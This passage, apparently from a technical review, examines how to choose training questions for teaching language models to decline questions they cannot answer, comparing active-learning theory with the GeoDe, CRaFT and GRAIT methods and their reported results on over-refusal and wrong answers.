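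A more basic difficulty is that a developer who selects questions by success rate has to measure the success rate first, and that measurement is the label. By the time the developer knows that the Olympics question is near the boundary, they have already labelled it, so selection saves no labelling work. Selecting by response certainty or with a probe avoids this, because neither needs a reference answer for the new question.

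A developer may still want a small training set, for example to reduce computing time. They would then need to choose the labelled examples that most improve the model's behaviour, and a theory about which examples to label doesn't directly address that choice.

### What noise does to the advantage

In the cut-off example, one wrong label can ruin the result. If the question at 0.5 is wrongly labeled as known, the developer never looks below 0.5 again and ends up with a cut-off just above it. Random sampling would be more robust, because other labels below 0.5 would contradict the wrong one.

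Probabilistic bisection is a version of halving that tolerates errors. The learner keeps a probability distribution over where the cut-off might be and always asks for a label at its median. Suppose labels are right 80% of the time, every position starts equally likely, and the label at 0.5 is "unknown". The learner multiplies the density below 0.5 by 1.6 and the density above it by 0.4, which gives an 80% chance that the cut-off is below 0.5. The next label is at the new median, 0.3125. A wrong label moves the distribution in the wrong direction, but later labels can move it back.

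Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* describes an algorithm of this type whose excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible rule, falls exponentially with the number of labels. The guarantee holds if every label is right with a probability clearly above one half, however close the example is to the cut-off.

Abstention labels don't meet that condition. With one sampled answer per question, the probability of the label "known" is the success rate itself, which is 0.5 at the boundary if τ = 0.5. Castro and Nowak use a number κ to describe how quickly labels become reliable away from the cut-off:

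|p − ½| ≈ c · dᵏ⁻¹, with k = κ

Here d is the distance from the cut-off on the scale and c is a constant. When κ is 1, p jumps across 0.5. When κ is 2, it crosses in a straight line, and for larger values it is flat around the cut-off. The best excess error that any method can guarantee after n labels is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

- n^(−κ/(2κ − 2)) with chosen labels, for κ above 1
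- n^(−κ/(2κ − 1)) with random labels.

The table converts these rates into the increase in labels needed to cut the excess error to a tenth.

| κ | Success rate near the cut-off | Chosen labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jumps across 0.5 | A fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| 2 | Crosses in a straight line | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | Flattens out | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
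| 10 | Almost flat | 63 times as many | 79 times as many |
| Approaching infinity | Flat | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice. It is also the natural assumption for abstention if success rates fall smoothly from famous questions to obscure ones. In that case, labeling questions near the boundary still helps, but far less than in the noise-free example.

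Taking more samples per question does not change κ. If the label is the majority verdict over 11 answers, the probability of "known" changes 2.7 times as fast around the cut-off as it does with a single answer. But a question with p = 0.5 still gets each label half the time. Experiments are needed to measure how often relabelling goes wrong on real questions.

### Letting the learner decline

One remedy for the trouble with coin-flip examples is to let the learner skip them. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, illustrate this with a problem that has only one example. Suppose its label is "known" with a probability of either 50.5% or 49.5%, and the learner has to predict it. Working out which prediction is better, with 95% confidence, takes about 27,000 labels. Choosing examples carefully can't reduce that number, because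 there is only one example. Now suppose the learner may decline to predict, with a loss of 0.49 for declining and 1 for an error. Even the better prediction has an expected loss of 0.495, so the learner should decline, and it needs no labels to work that out.

They prove a general version of this. For a cut-off on a line, getting within ε of the best rule can take on the order of 1/ε² labels without the option to decline, but only about log²(1/ε) with it. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by 2.25. However, if the penalty for declining is ½ − γ, the second bound also includes a factor of 1/γ², which is 10,000 at a penalty of 0.49. The guarantee therefore beats random sampling only when ε is very small.

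Their algorithm is impractical to run. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, give one that a computer can run efficiently. For each example, it maintains a range of plausible values for the probability of a positive label, and then does one of three things:

- If the whole range is above ½ or the whole range is below it, it predicts the more likely label and doesn't ask.
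- If the whole range is within γ of ½, it declines and doesn't ask.
- Otherwise, it asks for the label.

An ordinary uncertainty sampler has no equivalent of the second rule. It can keep requesting labels for coin-flip examples indefinitely, because more labels will never make them predictable. Zhu and Nowak call this noise-seeking behaviour. They prove that for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there are problems on which every uncertainty-based learner has an expected excess error of at least order 1/B. On the same problems, their algorithm very probably brings the excess error below a much smaller target.

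The questions that look worth labelling are therefore those whose side of the boundary is in doubt but can be determined. Once a hundred samples have shown that the Olympics question has a success rate close to 0.5, more labels for it are of little use, even though it is as near the boundary as a question can be.

The fast rates, however, don't carry over to abstention training, because both papers compare the learner with the best rule that never declines. A developer who trains a model to abstain wants it to match the best rule that *may* decline, which answers exactly when p exceeds τ. (By Chow's rule, a penalty of 0.49 for declining corresponds to τ = 0.51.) Zhu and Nowak point out that the gains from active learning disappear under this stricter comparison. In the worst case, the learner has to distinguish success rates just above τ from those just below it, which again takes on the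 order of 1/ε² labels. Allowing the learner to decline moves the hard cases from ½ to τ, and the task in abstention training is to find where p crosses τ.

### A rough idea of where the boundary is

Uncertainty sampling needs a rough estimate of where the boundary is before it can select examples near it. In Lewis and Gale's experiment, when the three starting headlines were unrepresentative of the topic, the method took a long time to find more relevant ones. Castro and Nowak note that practical active learners often do well with a few labels but fall behind random sampling as the number of labels grows, which suggests that the first labels mislead them.

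Uncertainty sampling can also reach different solutions from different starting points, some of them better than the solution found by training on all the data. Stephen Mussmann and Percy Liang explain why in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018). They show that the method in effect minimizes a smoothed count of the classifier's errors, even though the classifier is trained on a different loss. This count can have several local minima, and the starting point determines which one the learner reaches.

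For abstention, this premise is fairly safe. A developer can roughly locate the boundary before fine-tuning by sampling ten answers per question or training a probe on a few thousand questions. An estimate based on response certainty has one large gap, though, because an uncertainty sampler will never select consistent misconceptions, such as the one about polar bears' skin, whereas random sampling would include them in proportion to how common they are. The boundary also moves during training, so the estimate gradually goes out of date.

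### A simple rule

Halving works because a single number describes the boundary, and each label rules out half of the remaining possibilities. It no longer works if the true boundary has a shape that the learner can't represent. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy cite a 2006 result by Matti Kääriäinen that active learning may then need on the order of 1/ε² labels, even if every label is correct. Their own method, which lets the learner decline to answer, also avoids this problem.

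A boundary that the learner can represent may still be complicated. Castro and Nowak extend their rates to boundaries in d dimensions by adding ρ = (d − 1)/α to both denominators, where α measures how smooth the boundary is. With κ = 2, each tenfold reduction in excess error multiplies the advantage of chosen labels over random ones by 3.2, whatever ρ is. But at ρ = 10, a tenfold reduction takes a million times as many chosen labels, so the advantage has no practical use.

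Language models appear to fall between these extremes. Linear probes do much better than chance, so a simple rule captures a good part of the boundary, but not all of it. No simple rule based on activations will separate the near-identical pairs with opposite labels that Zhu, Ma and colleagues count in their conflict rate. Labels near the probe's plane would help position the plane but would not reveal these exceptions, some of which lie far from it.

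### Which errors matter

The payoff rule given at the start contradicts the last premise for any single question. The expected loss from wrongly answering or wrongly declining is |p − τ|, which is zero at the boundary. At τ = 0.5, declining a question with a success rate of 0.55 loses 0.05, while answering the question about Kalai's birthday loses 0.48. Castro and Nowak's excess error behaves the same way, since it weights each misclassified example by |2p − 1|.

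Even many errors near the boundary can add up to only a small loss. Suppose success rates fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 across the scale, and τ is 0.5, so the correct cut-off is at 0.5. The best possible average payoff is 0.125 per question. Placing the cut-off at 0.6 loses 0.005 of that, or 4%, and placing it at 0.51 loses 0.04%. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the correct cut-off. A developer therefore gets most of the benefit from putting the boundary in roughly the right place, and little from the extra precision that halving provides.

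Errors near the boundary do a different kind of harm if a developer also wants the model's confidence to be accurate on questions it answers correctly only some of the time.

### When uncertainty sampling saves labels

The premises can hold to different degrees, so it helps to know how much choosing examples reduces the number of labels needed. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, answer this for logistic regression, the formula An and colleagues' probe uses. They define data efficiency as the number of labels needed to reach a given error when examples are picked at random, divided by the number needed when the learner chooses them.

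The derivation starts from how much one label contributes to locating the boundary. In logistic regression, that contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the predicted probability of a positive label. It is 0.25 for an example on the boundary and 0.02 for one at p = 0.98, so the first label is worth about 13 of the second. Uncertainty sampling collects labels worth close to 0.25 each. Random sampling collects labels worth the average of p(1 − p) over all the examples. If the classifier is calibrated, this average lies between Err/2 and Err, where Err is the error rate that remains even with unlimited data. Dividing 0.25 by these limits gives

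1/(4 · Err) < data efficiency < 1/(2 · Err)

The result applies to very large numbers of labels. It assumes that the data are symmetric about the boundary and that a random seed set has already provided an approximate boundary.

Mussmann and Liang tested the relationship between data efficiency and error on 21 public datasets, starting with labels for 100 randomly chosen examples and ending with 1,000 labels in total. Data efficiency and 1/Err had a correlation of 0.79. On datasets with error rates below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling. On artificial data with two heavily overlapping groups, where even the best rule is wrong about 21% of the time, data efficiency never reached 1.1. When the groups were well separated and the minimum error was about 1%, data efficiency exceeded 5.

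The same formula gives a prediction for abstention labels. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each label comes from one sampled answer, even the best possible predictor gets the label wrong 25% of the time. The formula then puts the data efficiency between 1 and 2. If most questions are clear-cut and the error is only 5%, the data efficiency is between 5 and 10. Uncertainty sampling should therefore save the most labels on question sets with few questions near the boundary, where a random sample would be almost entirely clear-cut questions. These predictions come from a theory of simple classifiers and may not hold for fine-tuning a language model, which changes far more than the position of one plane.

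### Results with language models

Uncertainty sampling remains the most common choice among practitioners. In a survey of language-processing researchers, *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), 20 of the 48 people who answered the question about strategies named an uncertainty-based one, more than any other kind.

Active learning has had at least one striking success with large models. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) used it at Google to fine-tune models that detect unsafe advertisements. According to joejoe1313's (2025) summary, a language model first labels a large pool of examples, clustering finds where its two classes overlap, and human experts label only those confusing cases. Expert labels are expensive, and experts can presumably settle many cases that confuse the model, so the first two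 premises hold much better here than they do for abstention.

Comparisons with random selection have been less encouraging. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five ways of choosing fine-tuning examples by difficulty with random selection, which was consistently competitive and often the best. Training on half of the data gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of it, which suggests the datasets contained a lot of repetition. The paper argues that coverage, meaning how well the selected examples span the data, matters more than difficulty.

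*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of its own answers that a judge has ranked. The active method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain. It gave no consistent improvement over random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. This is an imperfect test of uncertainty sampling, because within those prompts the method picked the pairs where the model's implied preference was strongest.

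Active selection did help in one setting, when Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless. Random selection lowered the model's general benchmark scores by about 10 points on average with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed, and active selection largely prevented this. The differences were much smaller with two stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need only slight adjustment, so a random sample is informative enough. Flores and colleagues also found little benefit from active learning in translation, where it significantly beat random selection in only 7 of the 54 comparisons that used 100 examples.

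None of these experiments trained models to abstain, but if Oh and colleagues' explanation is right, it may well apply to abstention. Teaching a model to refuse based on a signal it already has, with a roughly correct threshold, would also be light steering, and a random mixture of questions might be enough for that. Experiments on abstention data should therefore include a random sample of the same size, because the better of the boundary-near and clear-cut sets could still be worse than a random one.

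## Label errors near the boundary and the results for clear-cut examples

The active-learning argument depends on labels being reliable near the boundary. Abstention labels are least reliable there, and researchers usually give this as their reason for excluding questions in that region. The methods GeoDe, CRaFT and GRAIT favour clear-cut examples in different ways, and they mostly beat standard relabelling on their own measures, but it is less clear whether cleaner labels are the reason.

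### How often relabelling gets the label wrong

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a question has a success rate of 0.3, so the model should decline it. A developer who samples one answer has a 30% chance of seeing a correct one and labelling the question "known". Ten samples are better. If five or more correct answers count as known, the chance of a wrong label is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.15, summed over k = 5 to 10

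where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the ten answers are correct. The same calculation for other success rates gives this table.

| Success rate | Right label at τ = 0.5 | Wrong with one sample | Wrong with ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | "I don't know" | 5% | 0.006% |
| 0.3 | "I don't know" | 30% | 15% |
| 0.45 | "I don't know" | 45% | 50% |
| 0.55 | Answer | 45% | 26% |
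| 0.7 | Answer | 30% | 5% |
| 0.95 | Answer | 5% | Under 0.001% |

Ten samples practically eliminate errors on clear-cut questions. At p = 0.45, they give a wrong label slightly more often than one sample does, because a five–five tie counts as known. Eleven samples can't tie, and would give a wrong label 37% of the time. If success rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, using ten samples instead of one cuts the share of wrong labels in the whole set from 25% to 12%. About nine-tenths of the remaining errors are on questions with success rates within 0.2 of the threshold.

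Labels are most often wrong right next to the boundary, but the expected harm from wrong labels is greatest some distance away from it. A model that follows a wrong label loses |p − τ| on that question, so the expected harm is this loss times the chance of a wrong label. With one sample, the expected harm is 0.0225 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.45, and it peaks at 0.0625 when p is 0.25 or 0.75. With ten samples, the peak is lower, at 0.038, and closer to the boundary, at about p = 0.37. These figures only count harm on the question itself, and a wrong label may also worsen the model's decisions on similar questions.

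These figures assume that sampling is the only source of error. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, measured how often labels stay the same in practice. They took 791,060 obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asked five open models about each one in Arabic and English, and sampled eight answers each time. A fact was "known" to a model if at least 75% of the answers were correct, "weak" if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and "unknown" otherwise. They then drew eight fresh answers from one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, for 5,004 of the facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known ones, but only 59.6% of the weak ones.

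Some of that instability is unavoidable, because a fact with a success rate of exactly 0.5 would be labelled weak only 82% of the time. The measured figure is well below 82%, which suggests that many of the facts labelled weak lie close to one of the two cutoffs.

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that one sample is enough to find questions a model should decline. In their data, when a model answered a question wrong once, the fact was unknown 91% to 97% of the time. But 71% to 88% of all the facts were unknown, which made a high rate easy to reach. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and τ were 0.5, the rate would be only 75%.

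More sampling doesn't help with grading errors like the one in the BSkyB example. When Aijaz and colleagues compared their text-matching grader with a language model that judged meaning, the two disagreed on 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, depending on the model tested. In most of these cases, text matching had rejected a correct answer.

### Discarding the middle or relabelling it

The simplest way to avoid sampling errors is to keep only questions on which all ten answers are correct or all ten are wrong. If success rates are evenly spread, this keeps 18% of the questions, and about one in 2,000 of their labels is wrong at τ = 0.5. The filter is less effective when a wrong answer is much worse than declining. At τ = 0.9, 31% of the questions with ten correct answers would have a success rate below the threshold, so the model should decline them.

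A developer could instead keep the questions in the middle and relabel them. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted a TriviaQA question as known only if all ten of the model's answers were correct, and used a refusal as the target for every other question. Under this rule, a question the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of being given a refusal as its target. After fine-tuning on this data, Llama-2-7B-chat declined 43% of the test questions it had previously answered correctly all ten times. The unanimity filter treats the same questions as known, but it drops the questions in the middle, so it doesn't train the model to decline questions it usually gets right.

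Cheng and colleagues also varied the cutoff from 0.1 to 1.0. As it rose, the fine-tuned model gave fewer correct answers and more warranted refusals, and their combined share of the test set grew. With a higher cutoff, more training examples are refusals, so the model declines more often, and more test questions count as ones it should decline. The growth in the combined share therefore doesn't show that stricter labels are more accurate.

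### GeoDe: questions far from the probe's plane

GeoDe, short for "geometric denoising", is An and colleagues' method for removing what they call the gray zone, the region around a probe's dividing plane where known and unknown questions overlap. It has four steps:

1. Train a probe on 10,000 graded TriviaQA questions, as described earlier.
2. Apply the probe to the other 77,600 or so training questions and measure how far each one is from the plane.
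3. Keep the farthest quarter.
4. Fine-tune the model on these, with the reference answer as the target where the probe predicts success and "I don't know" where it predicts failure.

The labels in the last step come from the probe, not from the model's own answers to those questions. If the probe wrongly predicts success, the model trains on a reference answer it may not know. Yang and colleagues suspected that this kind of training teaches models to make things up.

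The main score, "reliability", is the harmonic mean of an answer score and an abstention score. The answer score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of questions the original model got right that the new model also gets right, and the share of the new model's answers that are right. The abstention score is the harmonic mean of the share of questions the original model got wrong that the new model declines, and the share of the new model's refusals that fall on those questions. The new model gets no credit for correctly answering a question the original got wrong.

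To test whether distance matters, An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on the farthest, middle and nearest quarters. The table shows the results when the probe is applied at the end of the question. It also includes three baselines and a second test set, Natural Questions, made up of real Google queries.

| Training set | Answer score, TriviaQA | Abstention score, TriviaQA | Reliability, TriviaQA | Reliability, Natural Questions |
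|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter, probe labels (GeoDe) | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter, probe labels | 74.9 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter, probe labels | 75.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Random questions, probe labels (Probe-Tuning) | 75.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Random questions, labels from the model's answers (R-Tuning) | 75.8 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers (R-Tuning-01) | 75.5 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 60.0 |

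The farthest quarter is clearly the best of the three, and most of its advantage over the nearest quarter is in abstention. A probe on the end of the model's answer gave the same order on TriviaQA, with scores of 75.6, 74.1 and 70.5. The 74.1 is doubtful because all six scores printed for that quarter match those for Probe-Tuning with the same kind of probe, so one set may be a copying error.

The probe supplied the labels and did little better than chance close to the plane, so many labels in the nearest quarter must have been wrong. The nearest quarter therefore differed from the farthest in both position and label quality. Either difference could explain its lower score, so these results don't show that questions near the boundary make bad training examples.

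The baselines help a little. R-Tuning and R-Tuning-01 both take labels from the model's answers. Keeping only unanimous questions removes nearly all the sampling errors as well as the questions in the middle, yet it raised reliability by only 1.2 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. Among sets with probe labels, choosing the farthest quarter instead of random questions added 4.3 and 2.2 points. One reading is that selection helps more when the labels are worse to start with. On TriviaQA the nearest quarter also did about as well as random questions with probe labels, which is odd if questions near the plane are harmful, since a random set contains plenty of questions far from it. (With the other probe, the nearest quarter did 3.6 points worse than random.)

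The mix of labels may also have differed between the quarters. In another experiment, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their answers. As that share rose, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. An and colleagues don't report the share for each quarter, so a difference in the number of refusals could account for some of the gap.

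GeoDe does fairly well as a complete method. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, it scored 77.1 for reliability on TriviaQA, compared with 75.7 for Probe-Tuning and 74.4 for R-Tuning. On two smaller Qwen3 models, it beat R-Tuning in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.7 points. Its results were less consistent when the model also received a passage containing the answer. In that setting, the version that reads the end of the question scored 61.8, below R-Tuning's 63.7, while the version that reads the end of the answer scored 69.3.

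### CRaFT: conflicting and outdated labels

CRaFT, by Zhu and colleagues, is meant to reduce over-refusal, which they trace to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

A static conflict occurs when two questions have nearly the same activations but opposite labels. One pushes the model to answer and the other pushes it to decline, and because their activations are so similar, the model may end up declining both. Zhu and colleagues argue that response certainty can prevent this, but they are wrong to claim in their proof that, unlike entropy, the probability of the right answer can jump after a small change in activations. Both change gradually, because the softmax function that turns the model's outputs into probabilities is smooth. The label does jump, since it flips as soon as the success rate crosses the cutoff. Their selection still reduced the number of similar pairs with opposite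 labels.

A dynamic conflict is a label that goes out of date during fine-tuning, because the model may learn to answer a question that it is still being trained to decline. To find such questions in advance, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers almost perfectly, which they call rehearsal training, and then measure its success rate on each question again. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, the success rate rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5.

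That figure probably overstates how many labels go out of date, because it includes any rise, even one from 0.10 to 0.11. Their counts imply that the success rate rose on only 13% of the questions where it had been 0.5 or higher. Low rates mostly rose and high rates mostly fell, which could happen if rehearsal simply made the model's probabilities less extreme. On TriviaQA, where they measured success rates by sampling, only 12% of the low rates rose after rehearsal on 1,000 questions.

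CRaFT chooses its training examples as follows:

1. Measure the success rate and certainty of every question.
2. Run rehearsal training, and measure the success rates again.
3. Treat questions at or above the success-rate cutoff as candidates for answers.
4. Treat questions below the cutoff as candidates for refusals, but drop those whose success rate rose in rehearsal.
5. From the answer candidates, keep the ones with the most certain responses.
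6. From the refusal candidates, keep the ones with the *least* certain responses, and replace their answers with "I don't know".

The final set has four refusals for every answer, with 5,000 examples in total for MMLU and 10,000 for TriviaQA.

CRaFT's answer examples are clear-cut, but its refusal examples often aren't. On a four-option question, the model is least certain when it gives each option a probability of 25%, so step 6 favours questions with a success rate near 0.25. This step drops confident errors like the one about polar bears' skin, even though they are much clearer cases for declining.

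Dropping these questions may do little harm if training on them doesn't generalise. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares two kinds of hallucination. Each training set contained 1,000 examples of one kind, paired with refusals, and 1,000 correctly answered questions. After training on errors unconnected to any real knowledge of the subject, a LLaMA model declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After training on errors that drew on real knowledge of the subject, it declined only 33% of new ones. The second kind probably overlaps with confident errors, though the two are not the same. Declining 33% of these questions is still better than answering all of them wrongly.

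It is also unclear which refusals CRaFT used. The published algorithm keeps a failed question only if its success rate *fell* in rehearsal. On TriviaQA, that would exclude every question the model got wrong all ten times, because its rate can't fall further, and leave only questions the model sometimes gets right. A figure caption gives a looser rule, which excludes only questions whose rate rose. For MMLU, the published counts leave at most about 1,600 candidates for refusal with a cutoff of 0.5, but the stated proportions require 4,000.

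#### What the CRaFT scores reward

Zhu and colleagues evaluate models with their own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it through the area of a triangle, but it simplifies to

score = right − wrong × (original right ÷ original wrong)

where each term is a percentage of all test questions. The original model always scores 0. This is the payoff rule again, with a threshold τ equal to the original model's accuracy (if that model always answers). For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, each wrong answer costs about twice what a right one earns, so τ is about 0.67. The table shows that model's results.

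| Method | Right, MMLU | Wrong, MMLU | Declined, MMLU | Score, MMLU | Score, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt that permits refusal | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33% | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| Standard relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14% | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| CRaFT without rehearsal | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27% | 27.2 | 12.8 |
| CRaFT without certainty | 62.1% | 18.4% | 20% | 25.0 | 20.5 |
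| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37% | 34.0 | 21.5 |

CRaFT achieves the best scores by reducing wrong answers, not over-refusal. Selective risk on MMLU fell from 25% to 15%. However, it declined more than twice as many MMLU questions as standard relabelling, and the share it answered correctly was 10.6 percentage points lower. Across two models and four test sets, it gave fewer correct answers than standard relabelling in seven of eight comparisons.

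CRaFT is better than standard relabelling when τ is above 0.47, because standard relabelling gave 10.6 points more right answers but also 12.0 points more wrong ones. At τ = 0.5, the natural choice if a developer labels questions with a cutoff of 0.5, the payoff is proportional to right answers minus wrong answers. This difference is 43.7 for CRaFT and 42.3 for standard relabelling, a gap that could be due to chance on a test of 1,540 questions. The gap in the published score is 13.6 points, mostly because that score penalizes wrong answers more heavily.

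The two parts of the method don't improve every score. Selecting by certainty alone raised the MMLU score but lowered the TriviaQA score from 18.8 to 12.8, below the score for standard relabelling. The results also depend on a minor setting, the size of the rehearsal set. Across four sizes, CRaFT's MMLU score ranged from 27.7 to 34.0, and the main results use the size that gave 34.0.

### GRAIT: selecting by gradient

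Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, choose refusals by their estimated effect on the model. The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example shows how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. After one small training step on example u, the loss on another example v therefore changes by approximately

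−η · ∇L(u) · ∇L(v)

where η is the size of the step and ∇L is the gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on u also improves the model on v.

GRAIT starts by sorting questions into known and unknown at a success rate of 0.5. For each unknown question x, it computes g(x), the gradient with "I don't know" as the target. It then calculates two scores:

- Refusal influence is g(x) · ḡ(unknown), where ḡ(unknown) is the average gradient over all unknown questions. It is high if training on x would make the model decline unknown questions in general.
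- Stable influence is g(x) · (ḡ(unknown) − ḡ(known)), where ḡ(known) is the average over known questions, also with "I don't know" as the target. It is high if training on x would make the model decline unknown questions more than known ones.

GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest refusal influence and gives those with higher stable influence more weight in training. For the answers, it keeps the known questions with the highest success rates. Like CRaFT, it uses four refusals for every answer.

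As published, both scores are plain dot products, which favour examples with large gradients and don't measure distance from the boundary. The gradient tends to be large when the model assigns "I don't know" a low probability, so GRAIT may favour some of the confident errors that CRaFT drops.

On MMLU with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, GRAIT answered 50.4% of questions correctly and 6.9% wrongly, for a score of 36.4, compared with CRaFT's 34.0. Its lead was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model had not trained on, where it scored 34.3 against 21.4. Removing the weights lowered the MMLU score only to 35.5, so reweighting contributed little. The paper reports a correlation of 0.89 between how strongly an example pushed the model to decline unknown questions and how strongly it pushed the model to decline known ones, which helps explain this result. If nearly every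 refusal example has both effects, no choice of weights can prevent over-refusal.

Zhu and colleagues reran CRaFT using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. On TriviaQA with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, CRaFT's score fell from 21.5 to 2.0, and standard relabelling's fell from 18.8 to −0.5. GRAIT scored 18.5 under the same conditions. Switching to LoRA therefore changed the scores more than switching from standard relabelling to CRaFT. On Natural Questions, every fine-tuned version of this model scored below 0, while a prompt that permitted refusal scored 5.0.

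### An experiment to separate position from label error

Most of these comparisons set clear-cut questions with good labels against a set that is both closer to the boundary and less reliably labelled. To separate the two, a developer would need to train the same model on four sets:

| | Correct labels | Some labels deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut questions | A | B |
| Boundary-near questions | C | D |

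B and D should contain wrong labels at the rate that one-sample labelling would produce near the boundary. If C does as well as A, label error was the problem, and developers should take more samples instead of discarding questions. If C does no better than D, a question's position relative to the boundary matters apart from label error. B tests whether wrong labels would also make clear-cut questions less useful for training.

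All four sets need to be the same size, with the same share of refusals and a similar mix of subjects. The experiment should also include a random set for comparison, and the results should include selective risk at equal coverage.

Labelling set C correctly is practical. A question whose success rate is 0.1 from the threshold needs about 65 samples for a 95% chance of the right label, so 10,000 such questions would take 650,000 short answers. A developer also has to find these questions first, but could rule out most of the clear-cut ones with one or a few samples each. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that a similar scheme, which takes one sample for every question and more only where the first doesn't suggest "unknown", cuts the cost of labelling by a factor of two to three for reasoning models. Questions with a success rate very close to 0.5 are best left out, since neither label is meaningfully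 wrong.

In a simpler version for GeoDe, An and colleagues could keep their three quarters as they are but take the labels from repeated sampling instead of the probe. Some questions near the plane probably have success rates close to 0 or 1 that the probe fails to detect, and repeated sampling would label these correctly.

Research on ordinary classification gives some support for trying to correct labels before discarding examples. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) calls discarding boundary examples "generally suboptimal" and proposes asking experts to label them. The method assumes that the experts' labels are as good as clean data. For abstention, repeated sampling could replace the experts, except on questions too close to τ.

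No published experiment on abstention seems to include all four sets. The closest, a small test in the GRAIT paper, varies only the answer examples. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with the known questions that had the highest success rates, with randomly chosen ones, or with those that had the lowest rates, which were closest to the cutoff of 0.5. On MMLU they used the probability of the correct option as the success rate, so there was no sampling error. I have added standard relabelling and a column for right minus wrong, which is proportional to the payoff at τ = 0.5.

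| Answer examples | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rates (GRAIT) | 50.4% | 6.9% | 43% | 43.5 | 36.4 |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18% | 40.9 | 20.0 |
| Lowest success rates | 64.0% | 25.3% | 11% | 38.7 | 12.9 |
| Standard relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14% | 42.3 | 20.4 |

With randomly chosen answer examples, GRAIT scored no better than standard relabelling, even though it still used gradients to select its refusal examples. Nearly all of its advantage on MMLU therefore depends on choosing clear-cut answer examples, which CRaFT also does.

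Much of the effect is a change in how readily the model answers. If the model is trained to answer only questions with success rates near 1 and to refuse only questions with success rates below 0.5, it sees no example of answering a question with a success rate of 0.6, so it may well decline such questions. Standard relabelling attempted an additional 28% of the test questions compared with GRAIT, and its additional correct answers equalled 48% of its additional attempts. Standard relabelling is therefore the better choice when τ is below about 0.48.

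Training on answer examples near the boundary seems to have made the model worse at telling which questions to decline. It gave almost exactly as many right answers as the model trained with standard relabelling, but its share of wrong answers was 3.7 percentage points higher. Sampling error can't be the cause, so this is some evidence that an example's distance from the boundary matters in its own right, at least for answer examples.

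This evidence is weak because it comes from one model and the two versions also differed in how their refusals were chosen. Some labels may also have been wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured success rates with five solved examples in the prompt but trained and tested the model without them. A question with a measured success rate of 0.52 could easily fall below 0.5 without the examples, while one at 0.99 would probably stay well above 0.5.

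## Training on facts the model recalls only sometimes

GeoDe and GRAIT did best with clear-cut examples. The main evidence for using examples near the knowledge boundary comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a model answered more questions correctly after fine-tuning on facts it recalled inconsistently than on facts it always recalled. But they trained the model only to answer, so the result doesn't show which examples best teach a model to decline.

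### One category at a time

SliCK sorts facts into categories by how reliably PaLM 2-S recalls them. Gekhman and colleagues built a training set from each category, with 6,142 questions and their reference answers in each set. The sets had the same mix of 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and capitals, so none had more of the easily guessed kinds. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it knew from pretraining.

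Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. The researchers also recorded results at the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate development set, usually between the fifth and the tenth. All columns but the last show percent accuracy at that earlier epoch.

| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All, after 50 epochs |
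|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.0 |
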